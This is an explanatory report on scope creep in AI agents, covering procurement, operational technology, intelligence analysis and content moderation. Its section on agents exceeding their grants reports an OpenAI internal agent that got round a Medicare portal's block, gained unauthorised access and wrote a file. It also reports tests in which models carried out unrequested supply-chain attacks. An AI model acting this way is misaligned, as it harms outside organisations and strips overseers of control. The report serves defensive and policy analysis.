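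Human approval is the last of the six controls. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person who had to approve each contract change and large payment would have been the attacker's main obstacle, if she had checked the invoice itself and not just the agent's summary. A limit on single payments also needs a limit on the total. Otherwise, forty payments of $9,500 could each stay under a $10,000 threshold and add up to $380,000. Approval also works only if reviewers keep reading what they approve, and they tend to do so less over time.

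For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. That would have added little here, because the other agents already relied on the procurement agent's output and would have based their approvals on the same false statement.

The payments would therefore have gone through unless the system checked on whose behalf the agent was acting, restricted whom it could pay, or required an attentive person's approval. The other controls would have reduced the damage or led to earlier discovery. This supports the agencies' advice to layer controls, though layers add expense and delay, and the organisation in the story gave the agent broad access to avoid delay.

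The agencies' more general advice would have prevented the events in the story, because approving payments is not low-risk. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, widen access in stages, and consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. But their guidance opens by observing that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Deutsche Telekom's network agent makes few changes, but it is still hard to describe as non-sensitive. Operators who have already gone beyond the general advice have to rely on the individual controls.

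### Equipment that moves

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that monitors or changes something in the physical world, such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and the computers that control them. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It uses the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks. Level 0 holds the sensors and motors, level 1 the controllers that run them, levels 2 and 3 the supervisory systems, and levels 4 and 5 the ordinary business network. Models that forecast faults from sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from lower levels.

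Scope creep in access moves an agent down this map, as happened when each new connection brought the water utility's assistant closer to the pumps.

The agencies are firmest about physical safety. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce a plausible answer that is false. The agencies are less strict about other kinds of control. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to be careful with any system that acts directly, since a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room knows about it. Water that has left a tank during a fire can't be recovered, whereas an accountant could at least try to recover the money in the procurement case.

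They also recommend that the control network send the readings the AI needs to a location outside the network, and that the AI have no standing access to the network itself. The utility's controllers could have copied tank levels to a database on the office network for the assistant to read. The utility could not have connected the scheduling program this way, because changing a schedule requires access to the control network.

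A data diode, hardware that lets information through in only one direction, makes that boundary physical. With an ordinary connection, an administrator can turn read access into write access by changing a setting or, as at the utility, by accepting a supplier's default account. With a diode, somebody would have to buy and install a second link. Diodes are an expensive way to separate two networks, but the expense is useful because somebody has to justify a purchase before adding write access, which would otherwise be a small step that nobody questions.

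Suppliers also now build AI into some OT devices, and it may need an internet connection to work. An operator that replaces a worn-out controller could therefore add both a model and a new external connection to its system without intending to. The agencies advise operators to require suppliers to disclose such features, to ask whether the product works without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and to keep the ability to turn the features off.

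Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This depends on staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill. A separate CISA programme, CI Fortify, isn't about AI but is relevant here. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA wants operators to plan for cutting their OT off from business and third-party networks and running safely in isolation for weeks or months. The plant would lose access to an agent hosted in a developer's cloud as soon as it disconnected. If it could not run without the agent, the agent would have become essential to the service, even if it had been approved only for a lesser role.

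### Why the usual controls fit OT badly

The Five Eyes controls would be hard to apply at a pumping station. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with the US defence, energy and state departments and the FBI, explains why. Zero trust is an approach to security in which the system keeps checking identity and context, and doesn't trust a user or program just for being inside the network. Operational technology (OT) often stays in service for decades, must run almost without interruption, and in many cases was designed before anyone thought to check who was sending it commands. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption.

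The guide focuses more on people and suppliers than on AI agents, but its constraints apply to agents too. The table compares four of the controls with those constraints.

| Control | Difficulty in OT | What CISA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Operators may share one privileged account | Keep the shared credential in a secure store and change it regularly; where the equipment allows, set read and write rights for single data points |
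| Checks at each action | Old devices cannot check identity, and added delay can disrupt a process | Make remote users pass through one hardened computer that does the checking |
| Short-lived credentials | Access that arrives late can endanger safety | Grant temporary access where this is safe, for example in suppliers' maintenance windows, and keep closely audited emergency accounts |
| Separated environments | Separation has a long history in OT, but wrong settings and overly permissive rules undermine it | Keep validating the separation, and use one-way hardware where it fits |

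If the whole shift shares one account, that account is the easiest one to give to an agent, and it carries every right the shift has. Nobody can then tell from the log whether an action was taken by the agent or by one of the five people who also use the account. Under the December principles, the system should record AI decisions under an identity distinct from any ordinary machine or user identifier. On older equipment that supports only one account, the operator would have to make the distinction at the gateway.

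OT requirements conflict most with the general guidance over emergency access. CISA calls this access non-negotiable, because an engineer facing a burst main must not have to wait for a permission server. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that an agent stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain. Operators can follow both if only people hold emergency accounts. An operator that gives an agent an emergency account so that it can respond quickly at night bypasses most of the other controls.

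On 8 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Hardening DoW Critical OT Environments With ZT Principles*, mainly for defence and national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports the agency's view that the growing use of AI in OT brings new risks and new points of attack. The December principles acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT. They also carry a disclaimer that they create no legal duties, so an inspector would need another rule to object if a utility ignored them.

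### Agents that went beyond what anyone had granted

In all these examples, someone granted a right that was too broad or failed to withdraw one, which an operator can correct by revoking the right. In 2026, agents also went beyond what anyone had granted them. Those cases leave the operator no right to revoke, so they call for barriers that still hold when the agent tries another approach.

The best-documented case involves an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in Information Age's *Inside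 OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The test file still matters because it shows that the agent could write to the server, while the portal let the public read statistics. Access also widened from reading to writing at the water utility, but there an administrator had supplied the account, which nobody had done in Australia.

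Privileges are the firmest limit on an agent only if the software that enforces them is sound, and the portal was a dated system with a weakness. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the portal blocked the agent, which then found a way around the block. A person doing research would normally have stopped when blocked, and many older systems implicitly rely on users doing so.

None of the Five Eyes controls on agents would have helped Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, because it didn't operate the agent. OpenAI, which developed and operated the agent, could have restricted its access to the outside world. Services Australia could only have maintained the portal better or noticed the intrusion.

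OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. Albanese complained publicly about the delay and ordered investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

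At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, and conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. OpenAI had also confirmed that the agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. The number of organisations reflects only known incidents from OpenAI's review of its own records, and can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks ended without an incident.

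On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the affair. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 and has been considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. In the United States, the NSA listed a document on 16 October about preparing for incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". "Super Intelligence" is the term that a presidential order of September prescribes for AI. The title suggests that the agency now regards developers' own training and testing as a source of incidents.

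Simulations can measure how often agents exceed the scope of their task, a rate that incident reports lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with the company's filters against cyber attacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on systems outside the scope of its task without being asked to. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier the target relies on. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), along with a rate of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

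These figures were measured with the filters off, so they probably overstate what a customer with working filters would see. They also do not prove that the newer model is four or five times as inclined to exceed its task. Both rates count completed attacks, so a less capable model that tried just as often but failed more would have a lower rate. The outcome matters more to an operator than the cause. If each run carried the same independent risk, the probability of at least one such attack in ten runs would be about 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Even Sol's rate would be far too high for an agent that works every night.

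OpenAI found a related problem in its own tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It shelved the public release planned for October, as Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a release protects customers, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. Outside organisations therefore also depend on how well the developer contains its models during training and testing.

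An agent that strays and an agent sent by a criminal look much the same to the organisation whose systems they enter. Kwon made this point to the inquiry when he advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was sound, although it came from the company whose agent had got in. According to MeriTalk, CISA warned on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate their work, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The agency's assessment is that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. It therefore recommends familiar defences: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, applying least privilege, separating networks, and storing logs where an intruder can't alter them.

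## Intelligence analysis: from summarising reports to shaping judgements

In intelligence analysis, scope creep in purpose and in review matters more than scope creep in access. At a utility, expanded access can leave an agent in control of equipment. A model used by an analyst usually affects events only by influencing what people believe when they decide where to send ships and aircraft.

*AI and Expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to look where they can't and interpret what they have no time to read. When the service uses a model, it delegates part of that work again, and the decision-maker may not know which part.

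### What a model adds at each stage, and what it can get wrong

The work starts with collecting: intercepting messages, photographing sites, recruiting human sources and gathering open data such as ships' positions. Software adds scale. A Chinese firm, Jing'an, claimed in a social media post to have located more than 100 US warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US officials doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications but were concerned about them anyway. The error that comes with scale is bad input. Ships can broadcast false positions, and a system that gathers everything gathers those too. (Whose data an agency may feed to a model at all depends on surveillance law and on its contracts.)

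Sorting determines which of the day's reports a person reads. An analyst can tell a language model in one sentence what she is looking for, and it will go through more reports than her whole office could. She will notice and discard a report that the model wrongly forwards, but she won't know about one that it wrongly rejects.

Translation gives her a first look at material in languages nobody on her desk reads. Puscas points out that developers have far less training data for some languages than for others, so quality probably varies, and it may be lowest where the agency has the fewest linguists to check it. A fluent translation can also hide uncertainty about what a word means. "Centrifuge" may mean a machine that separates cream or one that enriches uranium, and a translator who knows the field would note the ambiguity.

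Qualifiers are the words a summary is most likely to drop. For example, "A source whose earlier reports we could not confirm says the crates may hold pumps" becomes "the crates hold pumps", which is shorter and reads better.

Assessing means deciding what the reports together imply and how likely it is. A model can suggest explanations the analyst hadn't considered, but it can also base a conclusion on something other than the evidence, such as how she phrased the question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which concerns data analysis in research, distinguishes the ability to find the right answer from the habit of letting only evidence determine it. Most benchmarks measure the ability. An agency that buys the model with the best scores may therefore get one whose conclusions shift under pressure, and its analysts may not notice.

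Briefing puts a finding into the form commanders expect. A model does this quickly and well, but the standard layout makes a weak finding look like any other.

If translating, summarising, assessing and briefing each preserve a caveat 90% of the time, independently of one another, the caveat reaches the commander only about 66% of the time.

Agencies have been moving their models along these stages. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 50 experts for a British study, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. They judged the models too error-prone for the highest-stakes work and saw them as "cognitive co-pilots" whose output people would check often. Models have improved a great deal since then. By April 2026 the CIA had tested 300 AI projects in a year, including in data processing and translation, and planned assistants that would draft assessments, verify findings and identify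 trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. It had also produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts" (*CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Defense One, 2026). The CIA announced this expansion, so it isn't scope creep in itself. But whoever drafts an assessment decides what goes in the first paragraph and what goes in the last, and it is hard to say when help with drafting becomes thinking. There is also pressure to move quickly. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said in a speech that it could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts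 AI*, 2026).

### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the story that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The CNN article relies on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the Pentagon has not commented.

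Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts that armed personnel prepared to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

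Nobody has said publicly what the chatbot was approved for, or even whether it was a commercial or a government product, so the case may not be scope creep in the strict sense. (A former official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".) It does show how few steps separate a question about a document from an assessment that sets forces moving, and the analyst needed no new privileges for any of them. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that officials looked at the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding. That check worked, but the report had already passed through everyone who might have made it earlier, and it is not known which checks they had applied.

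### What the sorter leaves out

A model can influence an intelligence assessment without writing any of it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports about a ship, and 60 of them bear on whether its cargo is military: 30 suggest that it is and 30 suggest that it isn't. The agency has approved a model only to pick out the relevant reports. The 30 that suggest military cargo mention missiles and front companies, so the model picks out 80% of them. The 30 that suggest otherwise are port invoices and crew lists, and it picks out 20%. The resulting selection has 24 reports suggesting that the cargo is military and 6 suggesting that it isn't.

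The analyst receives 24 reports that point to a military cargo and 6 that point away from one. She reads all 30 carefully and concludes that the evidence favours a military cargo by four to one, although the full file is evenly split. None of the reports she read was false, and a supervisor who checks her reasoning will find it sound because he has the same 30 reports.

The only way to detect this is to look at the discarded pile. If she reads a random 30 of the 970 rejected reports, she has about a 53% chance of finding at least one of the 24 contrary ones. If she does the same with a similar pile the next day, her chance of finding at least one over the two days rises to about 78%. That is a modest amount of reading for a good chance of discovering the sorter's blind spot, but a busy analyst would spend it on documents that are nearly all irrelevant.

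Scope creep in purpose adds to this effect. An older sorting program could only sort, but an analyst who uses a language model to sort her reports can ask it in the same window to rank them, summarise the top ten, and then tell her what the ship is carrying. Each request saves time, but the approval on file still covers only sorting.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A sorter that rejects too much makes errors of omission more likely.

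*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured errors of commission in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten images of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

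People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI: 20% for those with the least, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI seem to trust it more than those with none or a lot. But participants had got only about 53% of the practice images right, barely better than chance, and taking advice is sensible for someone who is guessing, while an analyst who knows her subject has more to lose by deferring.

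Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. These trials include those where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

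Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as aversion to algorithms. It would be a mistake to rely on that figure. The number of trials almost equals the number of all easier images with AI advice, so the figure probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

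A language model's answers run to paragraphs and can be partly right, unlike the identification of an aircraft as friendly or hostile. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this makes excessive reliance harder to define and measure. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), which comes closer to this situation, participants predicted people's incomes, or whether offenders would reoffend, with the help of an AI's prediction, and some also received a language model's written analysis. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they adopted the AI's wrong predictions. This suggests that written reasons neither eliminate automation bias nor clearly worsen it, at least outside intelligence work.

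The evidence on professionals is even thinner. Rheault (2026) surveys the field in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and calls human oversight its "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard. Rheault cites only one directly relevant result, in which expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones. There were ten reviewers, too few to establish a rate. The West Point cadets are a larger group, but they are students and their adviser was not a language model.

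### Two minutes for each summary

Even an unbiased reviewer needs time to check each summary. Suppose she reviews 40 a day and spends 10 minutes on each, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the agency then installs a faster model, the number rises to 200 and nobody hires a second reviewer, she has 2 minutes for each summary in the same working time.

It would be natural to think that she now checks a fifth as thoroughly, but it is worse than that. If reading a summary takes 2 minutes and opening one of its sources takes another 2, then with n summaries a day the number of sources she can check for each is

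(400/n − 2) / 2.

At 40 summaries a day, the analyst can check four sources for each. At 100 she can check one, and at 200 she can check none. She reads every summary and approves it if it sounds plausible, but sounding plausible is what language models do most reliably. She now logs 200 approvals a day instead of 40, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

She would do better to check 40 summaries against their sources, choosing some for their importance and the rest at random, and mark the other 160 as unreviewed. As an invented example, if 4 of the 200 contain a serious error, and she catches 80% of errors when she opens the sources and 10% when she doesn't, then checking a purely random 40 would catch an average of 0.64 errors a day, compared with 0.4 from skimming all 200. That gain is small. More importantly, recipients would know which summaries nobody had checked, and she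 would learn how often the model is wrong. Managers may dislike having four-fifths of the output marked "unreviewed", even though the label would be accurate.

The time a model saves was often when people noticed things. Staff at US Transportation Command used to spend hours on their daily briefing. Some of that work was drudgery, but during some of it somebody probably asked why a figure looked odd.

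### Secrets that leave, and secrets that move sideways

An analyst who pastes a classified report into a model on somebody else's servers has disclosed it, whatever the model answers. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025), a paper on research centres funded by the US government, recommends running models on the organisation's own machines when the data are sensitive, which prevents the most obvious kind of leak.

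Training a model on secret documents creates security and legal risks. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* warns of model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. Janjeva and colleagues add that information may be harder to remove from a model than from a database, which is a legal problem if the agency's right to hold it runs out. It is safer to keep the documents in a database that the model searches on request, because an administrator can delete them.

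Hosting the model in-house does nothing about movement within the agency. Intelligence services divide their secrets into compartments, which only people with a specific need may read, whatever their general clearance. If a model draws on documents d₁ to dₙ to write a summary, and L(d) is the set of compartments that document d belongs to, the summary has to carry the label

L(d₁) ∪ L(d₂) ∪ … ∪ L(dₙ).

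This rule has to cover every document the model read, including those it doesn't cite, because an uncited document can still influence the wording. The rule is safe, but one stray report from a small compartment means that most of the people who need the summary aren't allowed to read it, and somebody will be tempted to remove the label by hand.

The alternative is to restrict the model to documents that the analyst and her intended readers are all cleared to see. The same comparison of rights would have stopped the insider from using the patching agent to delete firewall logs. But the restriction can keep the model from finding unnoticed links between compartments, which are exactly what an agency hopes it will find. According to Hindustan Times, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for extending its models to "all classification levels". The problem will grow as the Pentagon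 does so.

### Safeguards, and the evidence for them

Linking each claim to its source lets a reviewer check the claim without searching for the source. The ship incident indirectly supports using such links, since the error came to light when officials looked at the underlying information. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* recommends reviewing cited sources and having software compare outputs with inputs, though it doesn't base this advice on a trial. Links don't show what a sorter rejected, and reviewers who have 2 minutes for each summary won't follow them.

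Many designers would also have the tool display a confidence level. The West Point cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians of the same age. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, but the experimenters had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets reasonably relied on a label that was unrelated to accuracy. An agency that displays confidence levels should therefore first check that claims marked 90% turn out right about 90% of the time.

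Warnings are a weaker safeguard, because a person in a hurry can read one and carry on. Janjeva and colleagues wanted explicit warnings in every interface to reduce over-trust. In July 2026, however, Libnanews (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior US commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors get past both. That figure moves back towards 30% if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or the model's conclusion, before forming her own view, so she should write down her answer first. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and most kept their answer after seeing the advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show how much the order helps.

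A supervisor can test reviewers by inserting summaries with known mistakes into the day's work, counting how many each reviewer catches, and removing the rest before they reach anyone. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, or 70%, and also finds 7 genuine ones. Then there were probably about 10 genuine errors, and 3 got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about half to 85%, and the estimate fails if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Still, the method addresses a question that Rheault lists as open: when human review catches AI errors and when it merely approves them. A supervisor using it would also discover within days that the reviewer with 200 summaries was missing errors.

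Solomon proposes a log for outputs used in a crisis, in which an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or above, or a civilian equivalent, records the prompt, the output and a short justification. If the same justification appears under forty different outputs, an auditor can see that they may not have been reviewed carefully, which a list of approvals alone would not show.

### Compared with what people already do

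A model's error rate means little unless it is compared with the same office's work without the model, because analysts missed and distorted things before they had chatbots. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 reports that it judged to fall short of its standards and lack political independence. The president's advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the board was looking for one kind of fault and itself answered to political leaders. But they show that a report can pass human review and stand for years before the agency retracts or revises it.

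The worst known intelligence failure of the Iran war also seems to have been largely human. Many critics blamed AI after an American missile killed more than 150 people at an elementary school, but former officials and others familiar with the campaign said people were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military Times cites preliminary findings that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that didn't show the school. The retired general Jack Shanahan, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and said targeting had declined as a career for two decades. Yet software had generated hundreds of coordinates in the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That pace makes it less likely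 that anyone will catch an outdated database entry, even if people are to blame for the entry itself.

Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

A model can also be the better choice even if it misses a larger share of the relevant reports it reads, because it can read more reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are relevant. Analysts have time to read 200, picked more or less at random, and miss 5% of the relevant ones among them, so they find 19. A model that reads all 1,000 and misses 20% of the relevant ones finds 80. Experienced analysts don't pick at random, which narrows the gap, but they would need a great deal of experience to close it. The argument for relying on analysts is that they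 have different blind spots, so one may notice what another missed, whereas every office that uses the same model is likely to miss the same 20 reports, perhaps all on the same subject.

A benchmark for intelligence agencies can measure the model's performance, but it matters more to compare analysts who use the model with analysts who don't. An agency could give two groups the same past questions, whose answers are now known, let one group use the model, and have both work at the real daily volume. It would have to count each group's omissions as well as its errors. It would also have to run the comparison before every analyst has the model, while some still work without it.

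## Content moderation: rules and categories that widen

Scope creep in purpose takes an unusual form in content moderation because the platform writes the model's purpose into its input, as a set of rules. An analyst widens the use of her model one question at a time, but a platform can change how its model judges every later post by editing one paragraph of those rules.

### From a written rule to a label

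*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats moderation as a classification problem. The model takes an instruction, a policy and a piece of content, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. It returns a label, that probability and its reasoning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, applies a policy that the operator supplies as text. In the packaged version that the software company Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons in writing before ending its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. The platform's other software acts on that label.

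Under a policy that prohibits threats to harm a person, the model should answer SAFE when somebody writes to a neighbour, "Park there again and I'll let your tyres down," because the threat concerns tyres. If the platform adds "or their property" to the rule, the same post becomes a violation. An older classifier would have needed newly labelled examples to apply the wider rule, and the request for money to label them would have given people a chance to ask whether the rule was wise.

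OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both models with Safety Reasoner, which the company uses internally, and a general model.

| Model | Every policy label right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
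| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught. The scores in the first column are much lower because a text counts as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy in the input. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies there were. If there were ten and the errors were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each would produce 46.3% overall. A platform that keeps adding rules should therefore expect more posts with at least one wrong label, even if the model applies the new rules as accurately as the old ones.

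OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model, and that the model is hard to run on everything a platform publishes because it is slow and expensive. Its reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given, so the reason it gives for a label may not be what produced the label.

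*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, also warns that a model can judge the same borderline post differently on two runs, and that a small change in a policy's wording can alter verdicts on posts unrelated to the change.

### Four ways to widen a rule

The most visible way to widen a moderation system's scope is to add categories. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policies may well be good, but a developer can paste them in within minutes, and deciding whether they should also apply to adults' posts takes longer.

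If each rule wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts, and the errors are independent, then k rules wrongly flag a share of

1 − 0.99^k,

which is 9.6% for ten rules and 18.2% for twenty. The total is lower if the same posts trigger several rules. Nobody who approved the eleventh rule would have seen these figures, because that rule by itself flags only 1%.

Some categories are also very easy to widen. Lu and colleagues study "male-female opposition", where the harm often comes from implying that a group is to blame or from making emotionally charged claims. An ordinary complaint about sexism at work could do both. They collected 50,000 posts and sorted them into four levels of risk, from safe to high. A single policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. The collection isn't a random sample of what people post, so the share affected on the live platform could be much smaller.

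Platforms can also lower the threshold for acting on a post. The model estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, and the platform chooses how high that probability must be before it acts. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% catches more violations but also more innocent posts. The published rule stays the same, so users cannot detect the change by reading it.

Next, the platform can remove posts that it used to flag. The model's output stays the same, and only the software that reads it changes. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta's language models began by giving second opinions and have since replaced roughly half of the company's human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content. This is not scope creep in the strict sense, because Meta announced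 the general direction in March 2026. The announcement (Meta, 2026) named scams and illegal content as examples of what the new systems would find and remove. Its readers might not have expected the systems to raise questions about political accounts by November.

Finally, a platform can move from judging posts to judging accounts. The example input in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the user's name, biography, stated country, number of followers and recent posts. This context can help distinguish abuse from a joke between friends, but it also means the same words can receive different verdicts depending on who posts them.

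Small error rates per post become large ones per account. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who gets three flags in a year, and the model wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts. Someone who publishes 200 innocent posts a year has about a 32% chance of being suspended, if the errors are independent. Real errors probably concentrate on people who write in a dialect, use a lot of sarcasm or discuss a sensitive subject. Fewer innocent people would then be suspended, but some would lose every account they opened.

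### Function creep and compliance illusion

In *Prompt Governance?*, presented in June, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) examine whether written instructions control models well enough for operators and governments to rely on them as much as they do. From 923 records, they selected 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and collected their claims about system prompts and similar instructions. They grouped the claims under eight goals, such as alignment, stability and security, and found both supporters and critics for each goal.

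Some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe outputs, and that operators can adjust a model's constraints without retraining it. But papers also report that models enforce stated rules unevenly, lose track of instructions in long contexts, and behave less consistently when guidelines multiply or conflict. Some found that models followed a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one.

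Neumann and colleagues use "function creep" to describe people adopting written instructions that work for one objective for other objectives, without evidence that they work there too. They are writing about the spread of prompts as a way of governing AI, but the same reasoning applies to the growth of moderation categories. If a platform extends a rule on threats against people to cover threats against property because the original rule worked, it is relying on evidence about threats against people.

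Their other term, "compliance illusion", describes an instruction that appears to satisfy a principle but doesn't reliably produce the behaviour. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies offer a model's system prompt as evidence that the model is ideologically neutral. A moderation model's prompt might include "Do not consider the author's political party." An inspector could read that and be satisfied, but to find out whether it works, she would have to give the model pairs of posts that differ only in the party they support and compare the verdicts.

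The review collects claims without repeating the experiments behind them, and many of the models in those papers are now old. It therefore doesn't measure how often written rules fail, and OpenAI's F1 scores show that a model can apply some of them fairly well. Still, the review establishes that success with one rule or model is a poor reason to skip testing the next.

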